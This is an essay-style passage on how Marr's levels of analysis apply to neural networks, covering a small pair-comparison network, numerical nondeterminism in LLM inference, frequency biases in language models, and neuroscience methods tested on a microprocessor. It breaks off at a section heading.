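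When the inputs are zeros and ones, for example, the network outputs 0 exactly when the number of ones is even. Engineers use this test, called a parity check, to catch errors in transmitted data. If a message should always contain an even number of ones, an odd number shows that an error occurred in transmission. This network therefore suits two quite different tasks, a psychologist's puzzle and error checking, just as the nine-weight network suits both auction bids and runners' times.

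The matrices also contain too much detail for the computational level. For instance, reordering the hidden neurons changes the matrices but not f, so it should not change the computational theory.

### The case for the algorithmic level

The matrices also describe steps in a definite order, as an answer to Zednik's how-question should. In this network we can put the steps into words: measure the two gaps, compare them, and subtract nearly their full size. The steps don't depend on what the machine is made of, so a person could follow them with a pencil.

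Marr's middle level is the most natural of the three placements, but the matrices alone don't give a complete description at that level, because it includes representations as well as steps. Like the notations in Marr's cash register example, a list of weights makes some facts easy to read off, such as the strength of each connection, and others hard. The activations also contain whether the first pair matches, but a reader can find this only after noticing that two particular neurons have equal activations exactly when the pair matches.

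A neuron's role also depends on the network around it. The first hidden neuron here computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is half of a test for whether two numbers match. In the nine-weight network that returns the larger of two numbers, the first hidden neuron has the same incoming weights from x₁ and x₂ and computes the same function, but its output is the amount to add to x₂ to get the maximum. McClamrock gives the mechanical example of an air valve in a carburettor, which is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them.

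Marr's 1976 scheme, with its extra level for mechanisms, would leave only the order of the multiplications at the algorithmic level.

### The case for the implementational level

A psychologist who starts from the short description, "compare the pairs", might ask how the network does the comparing. In the matrices, two neurons subtract the numbers in opposite directions, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero. Relative to the short description, the matrices describe the implementation, because they show how the system carries out each step.

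McClamrock doesn't think an implementation has to be physical, so on his view a description in terms of matrices can count as one. One program often relies on another, rather than directly on hardware, to carry out its basic operations. A Lisp program, for instance, can retrieve the first item on a list without specifying how the computer finds it, because a lower-level program supplies the method. Geiger and colleagues likewise treat implementation as a relation between two abstract models. They hold that even claiming a brain implements some computation first requires a mathematical description of the brain.

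### A level is relative to a question

Each of the three placements has some support, and McClamrock's paper helps explain why. He argues that Marr's scheme treats two kinds of change as one. The first is a change of grain, when we break a part into smaller parts. The second is a change of context, when we stop describing a part by its role in the whole and describe it only by its own properties. One can happen without the other. For example, assembly language translates the numbers in machine code almost one to one, so the grain is the same. But assembly language also shows what each number is for, and the same number may be an instruction in one place and data in another.

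We can make both changes in the pair-comparison network. Labeling the first two hidden neurons "first number larger, by this much" and "second number larger, by this much" adds context but keeps the same parts. Then merging them into one variable, "the first pair matches", also makes the parts coarser. The short description makes both changes at once, which is one reason it looks so different from the matrices.

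McClamrock proposes treating Marr's levels as three kinds of question about any layer of organisation in a system: what its structure is, what its parts contribute to the whole, and how its basic operations are carried out. How many such layers a system has is an empirical question. A system might have no layer that deserves to be called algorithmic, or it might have many, as a computer does when it runs one program on top of another.

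| Question | About the matrices | About the short description |
|---|---|---|
| What is the structure? | Three matrix multiplications, each followed by ReLU | Three comparisons |
| What do the parts contribute? | The first two hidden neurons show whether the first pair matches | The first two comparisons supply the results for the third |
| How are the basic operations carried out? | By a chip that multiplies and adds | By the weights and ReLU |

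The matrices therefore appear as structure in one column and as implementation in the other. We don't need to choose between these, because the matrices can be both, just as a sergeant is both a superior and a subordinate. This also applies to Pillow's complaint that nobody can say which level recurrent networks belong to, and to the 1985 exchange, in which McClamrock saw no point in arguing over who really had the algorithmic level.

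McClamrock argues that an explanation at any level must pass two tests, so not every explanation is acceptable. It has to come close enough to what the system really does, and it must not miss important generalisations or obscure important processes with irrelevant detail. "Compare the pairs" passes the first test for zeros and ones but fails it for arbitrary decimals. The matrices do much better on the first test but worse on the second, since a reader could study all 36 weights without realising that the network has anything to do with matching.

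*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* takes a similar view of larger networks. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features depending on the settings they choose, and what looked like one feature can split into several. Many of them see this as a problem because they expect a network to have one true set of parts. The paper argues that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is correct, and that the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

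This seems right about which description to use, but the facts don't depend on that choice. The limit in the pair-comparison network is 199 regardless of what someone wants to know about the network.

### When a program can only be run

The pair-comparison network is an example of what people can miss when, as Marr complained, they can only find out what a program will do by running it. Someone who tested the network on millions of inputs, all whole numbers below 100, would never see an error or have reason to suspect one, although two lines of algebra are enough to reveal the limit.

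In his 1977 paper, Marr explains why such algebra may not always be available. A Type 1 theory describes what the computation is and why it suits the problem, separately from any algorithm. A Type 2 theory is needed when many processes act together and their interaction is "its own simplest description". His example is protein folding, where many forces act on the molecule and a few of them are decisive at each moment. A simplified theory would have to ignore some forces, and sooner or later one of those would matter. He adds that there is a spectrum of cases between the two types.

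If a trained network were purely Type 2, no accurate description of it would be much shorter than its matrices, and it would be a mistake to look for one. But Marr warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't show that there isn't one. A simple theory can be hard to see in a large, clumsy program because of all the small decisions that went into writing it. The pair-comparison network is a tiny example, because its theory fits in one sentence but is hard to see in its 36 weights.

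Marr suspected that English grammar might have only a Type 2 theory, with rules that are more like useful conventions than deep principles. If he was right, some of what a language model learns may also have no neat summary. He harshly criticized programs that had no theory and also worked badly. Language models work well, so they would at least count as Type 2 successes, but their success isn't evidence for or against a Type 1 theory of them.

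### Below the matrices

A matrix-by-matrix description of a network is above Marr's implementation level, even though it contains every weight. The matrices don't specify the order in which a chip adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums depend on that order.

For one input to the pair-comparison network, the order of subtraction changes the answer. For (1, 0, 199, 0), the larger gap is exactly 199 times the smaller, so the exact output is 198 − 0.99 − 197.01 = 0, or "same". But the common 64-bit number format, which keeps about 16 digits, cannot represent 0.99 or 197.01 exactly. In this format, subtracting 0.99 first gives 0, but subtracting 197.01 first gives about 0.000000000000009. Because that is above 0, the answer becomes "different", even though the weights and the input are the same.

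The effect is easy to see in language models, which add up far more numbers and usually store them with fewer digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, was 0, so the model always took the token with the highest score. All the answers should have been identical according to the network's mathematics, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

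The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one small difference can change the rest of the text.

What one user gets from a server depends on how busy it is with other people's requests. The server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the software divides long sums among the chip's cores differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. Many people blame the parallel cores, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the cause here, since multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on one chip gave exactly the same result every time.

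The researchers then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out matrix multiplications and similar operations, so that the order of the arithmetic no longer depended on the batch size. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The weights and the prompt had stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the differences came from a level below the matrix description.

The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34%.

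The differences can matter more than two names for Feynman's birthplace. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that batch size, chip count and chip version can all change a model's answers. The problem is worse in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, because a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain and affect the model's accuracy.

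Rounding can also affect training. Developers often use one program to generate a model's answers and another to update its weights, and the two round differently, so the same weights behave like two slightly different models. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this, its performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the researchers added a correction or made the two programs produce identical results.

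A matrix-by-matrix description could be extended to include the number format and the order of every addition, but it would then describe one program on one kind of machine. It would also need to include the batch size, and it would still leave out the transistors. Most questions, such as why a model mentions Feynman's birthplace at all, can be answered without this extra detail. It becomes relevant when someone asks why 8 out of 1,000 answers contained "New York City", much as Marr thought that an afterimage calls for an explanation in terms of physical mechanism.

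### "Just matrix multiplication"

A network has several correct descriptions, which is relevant to the common argument that language models lack understanding, reasoning or some other ability because they are just matrix multiplication.

The premise is false if taken literally, and the pair-comparison network shows why. Without ReLU, its three matrices combine into a single matrix whose four entries are all 0. The output is therefore 0 for every input, so the answer is always "same".

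No other choice of matrices would help, because without ReLU the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The outputs for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) must therefore have the same total as the outputs for (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). But the answer should be "same" for the first two inputs and "different" for the other two. If "different" means an output above some cutoff and "same" means any other output, the second total would have to be larger than the first.

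A defender of the argument will probably say that "matrix multiplication" was shorthand for simple arithmetic, including steps like ReLU. Millière and Buckner (2024) reply to this broader version in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They call it the "Redescription Fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a system cannot have some mental capacity, or be a good model of it, merely because we can also describe the system in less abstract terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

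Millière and Buckner accept such arguments as valid when they come with evidence that a system of the type described cannot have the capacity. The argument about weighted sums provides this evidence by proving that matrices alone cannot compare the pairs. The proof no longer applies once ReLU is included, and the 36 weights show that simple arithmetic can do the task. Anyone who thinks that simple arithmetic cannot amount to reasoning needs a comparable argument about reasoning.

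The reply also doesn't establish that language models reason or understand, since plenty of systems made of simple arithmetic do neither. Millière and Buckner think that a model's architecture, size, training objective and data are often not enough to settle such questions. They want evidence about what the trained model does and how it processes information internally. The pair-comparison network also gives reason for caution. It solves a puzzle that pigeons can't solve, but only within a limited range of numbers, and psychologists care about the puzzle because people can apply the idea of sameness to things they have never seen before.

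### What the matrices supply for each question

The matrices contribute something different to each of Zednik's four questions:

| Question | What the matrices supply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What does the network do? | The output for any input, apart from rounding | A short statement of f, if there is one, such as the rule about gaps more than 199 times as large |
| Why does it do that? | The function f, which someone can then compare with a regularity in the world | What the inputs and outputs stand for, which inputs occur in practice, and whether "different" is a mistake for (1, 0, 200, 0) |
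| How does it do that? | Every activation between input and output, and every operation that produces it | Which activations belong together and what they represent, such as the two neurons that show whether the first pair matches |
| Where does it happen? | The position of each weight and neuron in the network | Which chips do the work, how they store numbers, and in what order they add them |

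## Does the exact input-output function say why a network behaves as it does?

A network's matrices fix its input-output function f exactly, but philosophers disagree about how much of Marr's computational level is covered by specifying that function. Frances Egan holds that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes, such as addition or integration. She calls an account of what the system's states represent a gloss, which helps people connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain but isn't part of the theory. Oron Shagrir, in a 2010 article on Marr, holds that the theory must also show that the function mirrors a relation in the environment. Zednik turned this condition into his why-question.

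### Marr's edge detector

Marr's account of how the eye finds edges shows what each philosopher would count as complete. An image assigns a brightness I to every point. Marr and Ellen Hildreth proposed that the visual system blurs the image slightly, takes its second derivative, and marks the places where the result passes through zero. They wrote the filter as

∇²G ∗ I

where G is the bell-shaped curve that does the blurring, ∇² adds up the second derivatives in the two directions, and ∗ means applying the filter at every point of the image.

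Without the blurring, the calculation for a single row of pixels adds the brightness of each pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel's own. The row 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 gives 0, 6, −6 and 0 for the four inner pixels. The sign flips between the third and fourth pixels, where the brightness jumps.

Marr wrote that, from a computational point of view, this formula specifies precisely what the retina does. Egan takes this literally. She holds that the theory is complete once it states the function, so a device that applied the same filter to sound would have the same computational theory. Shagrir holds that we must still explain why a second derivative is the right thing to compute for finding edges. It is right because light reflected from a scene tends to change abruptly where one surface ends and another begins, so the zero-crossings in the image line up with boundaries in the world.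 If a projector throws stripes onto a blank wall, the filter marks edges where no object ends. Shagrir's explanation of why the filter suits its task doesn't hold for that wall, though Egan's theory still applies because the filter computes the same function.

Egan accepts that explaining how an animal sees requires facts about its normal surroundings, so the dispute is only about whether those facts change what its cells compute. She denies that they do. Shagrir's account is the better reading of Marr, because Marr counted the "why" as half of the computational level.

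### Do a network's matrices name a function?

Suppose one layer of a trained image network applies the weights 1, −2 and 1 to every run of three neighbouring pixels. The layer computes a second derivative, and Egan would require no further explanation. Shagrir would also want to know what the inputs represent, because the same layer, given daily temperatures instead of brightnesses, would find when the temperature is changing fastest.

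Most networks compute a function that has no such convenient name. Their f is a long composition of matrices and nonlinear steps, and nobody has a shorter description of it. It is still a function in the mathematical sense, since it assigns one output to every input. But naming the functions in Egan's examples explains something because people understood them before anyone applied them to an eye or a brain. Someone who learns that the retina computes a second derivative can use a calculus textbook to work out, for instance, that the filter ignores both uniform brightness and a steady gradient, whereas no textbook covers the function that a typical network's matrices define.

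A network made of matrices, biases and ReLU is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs divide into regions with one linear formula in each. With 8 hidden neurons there are at most 2⁸ = 256 regions, one for each pattern of neurons switched on and off. With 300 hidden neurons there are more possible patterns than atoms in the observable universe. But these facts hold for every network of this kind, so we can't use them to explain what is special about one of them.

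An unsummarised f therefore satisfies Egan's requirement as worded but doesn't serve its purpose. It can fall short to different degrees, and the failure can be temporary. The pair-comparison network's 36 weights looked arbitrary until a little algebra reduced them to a rule about gaps. Nobody knows whether a comparable summary exists for a large language model, and even a good one would leave Shagrir's question unanswered.

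### The training objective as the missing reason

People decide what a network's training will reward, so trained networks seem to offer a shortcut to the computational level that nobody has for the retina. This is why Ku and colleagues put the training objective at that level. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed argument for doing so, and compares language models with animals that evolved to solve particular problems. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds.

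Following the psychologist John Anderson, they describe the problem a system solves by its goal, its environment and its limitations. For a language model these are next-word prediction, Internet text and the neural network architecture. Their reasoning then starts from Bayes' rule. A model that continues a text should choose the output with the highest probability given the input, and

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

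The denominator is the same for every candidate output, so only the other two terms matter. P(input | output) measures how well a candidate fits the input. P(output) is how likely the candidate is as a piece of text, whatever the input.

When a task has only one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, P(output) should make no difference, because every wrong answer has a fit of zero. But a trained network rarely learns the fit perfectly, so it gives some wrong answers a fit slightly above zero. A common wrong answer can then score higher than a rare right one. The correct decoding of one message in the experiments was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "owl" a fit 20 times higher than "own", but that "own" is 1,000 times more likely at the end of that sentence. "Own" then scores 50 times higher than "owl". GPT-4 did answer "own",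 and in other sentences it changed "otters" to "others" and "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility".

McCoy and colleagues explicitly analyse the model at Marr's computational level, so their argument concerns the problem it solves. They don't specify the steps it takes or claim that it calculates these two terms separately. From this analysis, they predicted that models would do better when the right answer is likely text, and better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They also expected likely inputs to help, but less.

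### Thirty letters and twenty-nine

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Most of these tasks have a simple method that works equally well in every case. For the cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, they used three sets of sentences. The likely sentences came from a news site. To make the less likely ones, they replaced some words with improbable words of the same length, and they then shuffled the words of those sentences to make the least likely set.

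For counting, they gave the models lists of 1 to 100 letters or words, with 30 lists of each length. In the most striking contrast, which Ku and colleagues report, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list had 30 letters and 17% of the time when it had 29. That would be 29 correct answers out of 30, compared with 5 out of 30. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on this and some of the other tasks.

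| Task | Likely or common case | Accuracy | Unlikely or rare case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count letters | 30 letters | 97% | 29 letters | 17% |
| Decode a cipher (shift of 13) | Likely sentence | 51% | Shuffled, unlikely words | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | Likely sentence | 97% | Shuffled, unlikely words | 53% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
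| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |

Difficulty alone does not easily explain the pattern. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text as its reverse. In contrast, people mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%). When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in web text (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70).

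This is good evidence for the predictions, but the objective explains less than the argument implies. The preference for 30 over 29 comes from the frequencies in the training text, not from next-word prediction alone, and a model trained on text full of 29s should make the opposite mistake. A perfect next-word predictor would make neither mistake if the counts in its training text were usually correct, because the best continuation after 29 letters would then be "29". The errors appear only because the network has learned the task imperfectly, which is a fact about the network. McCoy and colleagues' theory predicts the direction of any errors, but not how many there will be.

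### Does the effect persist?

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, on some of the same tasks and found a weaker form of the effect. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. On rare tasks it did much better than earlier models, and the gap between common and rare versions nearly vanished. The gap returned when the tasks were harder, for example when the model had to sort words that all began with "i". Even where accuracy was equal, the rare version could take more tokens, and the model used far more to form acronyms from second letters, which it did almost perfectly, than it used on the common version.

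For models from 2025 and 2026, the evidence is mixed and much of it is indirect. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes famous puzzles that researchers altered to make them trivial. Even reasoning models gave the solution to the original puzzle about a fifth of the time, as we would expect if familiar text biases models towards the familiar answer. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with it. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way, so we can't detect an effect on errors in those models.

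Longer counts still produce errors. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count runs of identical items. Half of the models could count no further than about 50 items, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. Turning on reasoning didn't change the median across 77 models, although it used 224 times as many tokens. Many wrong answers were round numbers, as McCoy and colleagues would predict. But Dai and Fan didn't compare common and rare numbers of similar size, and some of the models' errors followed a different pattern. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short, so it wasn't just defaulting to a common number.

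Programming languages provide another test of rare tasks. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave models the same 80 problems in common and obscure languages. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript but at most 11% in any of five obscure languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. These languages are rare, but their inventors also made them awkward on purpose, so rarity can't explain the whole gap. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then let models run and correct their code. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck, mostly by using Python, a common language, to generate the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this method, it solved 29.

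The most direct evidence comes from inside the models. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, examined the last matrix of a language model, which turns its final activations into a score for every token. They found a single direction in the activations that approximately encodes how often each token occurs in ordinary text. The model's prediction for a token w then splits into two parts:

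P(w | context) ∝ (frequency of w)^λ × (support for w from the context)

λ sets how much common tokens benefit from their frequency, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. In the models tested, λ was high at the start of a text and fell as the context became more informative. It stayed high when the words were shuffled, so the fall depends on the information in the context rather than its length. Larger models generally relied less on frequency, and reasoning models relied on it less than the models they were built from. Artificially lowering λ improved a small Llama model's results on school mathematics problems.

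The formula closely resembles McCoy and colleagues' version of Bayes' rule, though it covers only the frequency of single tokens, not the probability of whole answers. It also fits the overall trend, in which a bias towards common text remains in recent models but matters less as they get better at using the context. In Llama 3.1 70B, λ even fell below 0 in long passages, so the frequency term worked against common tokens.

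### Predicting which function a network will learn

The experiments above predict the direction of a model's errors. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) set out to predict a network's actual outputs. They used rational analysis, a method from psychology that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under given constraints. They studied in-context learning, where a network learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

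Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in three settings. In the simplest, an urn contains balls of several types, and the network receives a series of draws and has to predict the next one. In the second, it fits a line to noisy points, and in the third, it assigns labels to items. In each setting, they varied D, the number of different tasks (such as urns) in the training data, and N, the number of training steps.

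A network could solve the urn problem in two ways. A memorising predictor infers which training urn the balls probably come from. A generalising predictor assumes that any mixture is possible and estimates it from the draws. Suppose there were only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the draws so far are 6 red and 4 blue. The first urn is 81 times as likely as the second to produce these draws, so the memorising predictor gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. The generalising predictor gives it 7/12, or 58%. The memorising predictor is better if the urn is one of the two, but worse if it's new.

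The researchers found that their networks moved between these two predictors. With many different tasks, a network behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, it often generalised early in training and shifted to memorising later. To explain this, they treated the network's output as a weighted average of the two, with the balance given by

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

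Here ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data, and K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors. The weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), so the two predictors have equal weight when η is 0. Early in training, the complexity term dominates, so the simpler, generalising predictor gets more weight. As N grows, the memorising predictor's better fit matters more. Each additional urn makes the memorising predictor more complex, which delays the switch to memorising.

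Only α, β and γ are free, and the researchers set them by fitting the formula to some of the networks' outputs. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor and taking the smallest file. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs very well, including under conditions they hadn't used for fitting:

- For fitting lines, it explained 97% of the variation in the outputs on average.
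- For labelling items, it agreed with the networks 92% of the time on average.
- For urns, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97.

It also correctly predicted that the time until a network switches to memorising would grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks.

These results come close to satisfying both Egan and Shagrir. The two predictors are functions that statisticians understood long before transformers existed, and each mirrors a relation in the network's environment between draws and the urns they come from. The researchers found the match without examining the network's weights.

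Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge clear limits to this success. They chose settings where two predictors are enough, tested the formula on the kinds of sequence the networks were trained on, and used a measure of complexity that is only a rough guide to what is hard for a transformer. A chatbot performs countless tasks, and nobody has a short list of candidate functions for it.

The experiments also weaken the idea that the objective alone explains why a network behaves as it does. Every network in a given setting was trained to predict what comes next, yet some memorised and others generalised. Memorising almost always does better on that objective, so an explanation based only on the objective would fail to account for the networks that generalised. Wurgaft and colleagues had to include the variety of the data, the length of training and a preference for simple solutions in their explanation.

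### Not only next-word predictors

McCoy and colleagues recommend thinking of a language model that solves mathematics problems as a next-word predictor that people are using for mathematics. The philosophers Stephen Downes, Patrick Forber and Alex Grzankowski accept that developers build and train models to predict tokens, but argue that we lose important explanations if we say that this is all the models do. They compare the token-prediction view with the gene's-eye view in biology, which describes evolution as competition among genes. Even if every trait of an animal exists because it helped genes to spread, that doesn't explain how the animal develops or how its eye works.

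The objection is a fair warning, but McCoy and colleagues don't make the strong claim it targets. They say that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them, and they don't expect a model's goals to explain all of its properties. The objection is stronger against anyone who treats next-word prediction as a complete explanation of why a model behaves as it does, since that explanation is the same for everything the model does.

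Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, suggest that a more specific answer might come from the symbolic systems, such as logic, grammar and programming languages, that produce much of the training data. They use these systems to describe the problem at the computational level. On this view, a model closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark because Python requires it, and next-token prediction explains why learning Python's rules is useful. Explaining the behavior by Python's rules is much closer to Marr's account of the cash register, where the reasons for adding were facts about shopping.

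### What happens after next-word prediction

McCoy and colleagues left out the later training that tunes a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. They reasoned that next-word prediction takes up much more of the training and so probably shapes a model more. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete analysis must include every kind of training a system has had.

Later training can reverse the effect of the first stage. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that tuned models avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number, but versions trained only to predict text do not. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that most leading models use more rare word sequences than people do. The effect was small or absent in a base version of the open model Olmo, but large in the version trained to reason. Neither finding contradicts the experiments on ciphers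 and counting, which concern tasks with one right answer. But someone who knew only that language models learn to predict likely text would have guessed wrong about both.

Training also doesn't dictate how a network computes its outputs, or what it does with inputs it never meets, because it scores only the outputs it sees. If the pair-comparison network were trained only on zeros and ones, it could get a perfect score whatever it answered for (1, 0, 200, 0). *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on counting the items in identical lists of 3 to 15. Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time for lists of 10 but only 5% of the time for lists of 11, where it tended to answer 12. Llama 3.1 70B usually answered too low. OLMo 2 32B often gave the same few numbers, and how often each number appears in 50,000 of its training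 documents didn't explain which ones.

All these models started by learning to predict the next token, so that objective can't explain why they fail differently. Some of the difference may come from later training. In Qwen, the gap between even and odd lengths existed before instruction tuning and widened afterwards. A training objective is best seen as part of the answer to why a network behaves as it does. Researchers can use it to decide which errors to look for, but they still have to find out which regularity the trained network's f tracks.

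### Word probabilities as a theory of reading

Psychologists who study reading face the same issue from the other direction, because they use a network's f as part of a theory about people. Surprisal theory holds that a word is harder to process the less predictable it is. The measure of difficulty is

surprisal = −log P(word | context)

so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Researchers now usually take these probabilities from a language model and check how well they match the time people spend on each word. Many describe the result as a computational-level theory and count it as an advantage that it works whatever structures a reader builds in the head.

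Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, argue that a good fit of this kind isn't yet a theory. In one experiment, they took about 3,000 sentences that people had completed, such as "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", where common answers included "sour" and "salty", and compared how often people gave each answer with the probabilities from three small language models. The best correlation was about 0.45. The final probabilities from two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.92. But when the researchers read off provisional predictions at each layer, Pythia's improved gradually, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the very end. They conclude that the models represent different theoretical commitments about how prediction works, and that researchers overlook these differences when they treat the models'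 probabilities as equivalent.

This experiment doesn't refute the claim that surprisal belongs at the computational level. Marr expected different algorithms to carry out the same computation, so differences between layers are compatible with a shared computational theory. The third model, RoBERTa, supports the critics better. It was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, which is a different problem from the one facing a reader who hasn't yet seen the rest of the sentence.

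Their complaint about fitting is stronger. A language model's probability comes from a composition of matrices that no one has summarised. We can know that it correlates with reading times without knowing which properties of the sentence made the word predictable, or why a reader should be sensitive to them. When John Hale introduced the theory in 2001, he took the probabilities from a parser, a program that works out a sentence's possible grammatical structures. Anyone who disagreed with him could point to a structure and say why people would or wouldn't expect it.

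## Does complete access to the weights reveal the algorithm?

A network's weights provide all the data that an account of its algorithm could need, but researchers still have to infer the algorithm from them. They have tested how well people can make this kind of inference by using systems simple or familiar enough for someone to check the answer.

### Three video games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. The Atari games console had a nearly identical version. Engineers had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from this map can run the original games and shows the state of every transistor at every moment.

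Engineers also know how the chip works at every higher level. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. That circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce a similar description.

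Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the machine could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
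| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors they report.)

The chip's transistors do small, general jobs, such as part of an addition, that any program may need. One of them could be essential to a single game just because that game's opening instructions use it and the others' don't. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. The results would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

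Their other analyses found real patterns, but these were hard to interpret:

- **Wiring.** A program that grouped transistors by their connections found one group that stores bits and others that mostly invert signals. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show how it computes.
- **Tuning.** Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons respond to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they singled out had no direct role in setting it.
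- **Rhythms.** Average activity in different regions of the chip rose and fell in rhythms that looked like brain waves. These were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence.** A statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's correctly showed that the registers, which are small internal stores, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
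- **Compression.** When they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

The last of these comes closest to a discovery about how the chip works. But someone who knew only that the chip has a clock and a read-write signal couldn't explain how it adds.

Jonas and Kording discuss several objections to the comparison. Neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors, and brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. They reply that these differences give no reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. A more serious problem is that starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. They agree that damaging the chip would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but point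 out that neuroscientists can rarely isolate one function either. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip has them.

Neural networks also differ from the processor in what they store. The programs that make Donkey Kong different from Space Invaders are stored outside the processor, so no study of the transistors alone could find them. A trained network's weights hold whatever it has learned, so researchers have a better chance of finding parts specific to a task, as OpenAI did with the circuit for closing quotation marks. In both systems, though, disabling a part can stop a behaviour even if producing that behaviour isn't the part's function.

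Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, describe two directions research can take. One starts from an ability, such as the barn owl's ability to locate sounds in the dark, and looks for the mechanism behind it. The other starts from a physical finding, such as nerve fibres of steadily varying length in the owl's brain, and looks for the ability it supports. They object to giving priority to the second direction, which Jonas and Kording's methods take. Research on small networks that do arithmetic mostly takes the first, because the researchers choose the task and already understand its mathematics.

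### Adding by rotation

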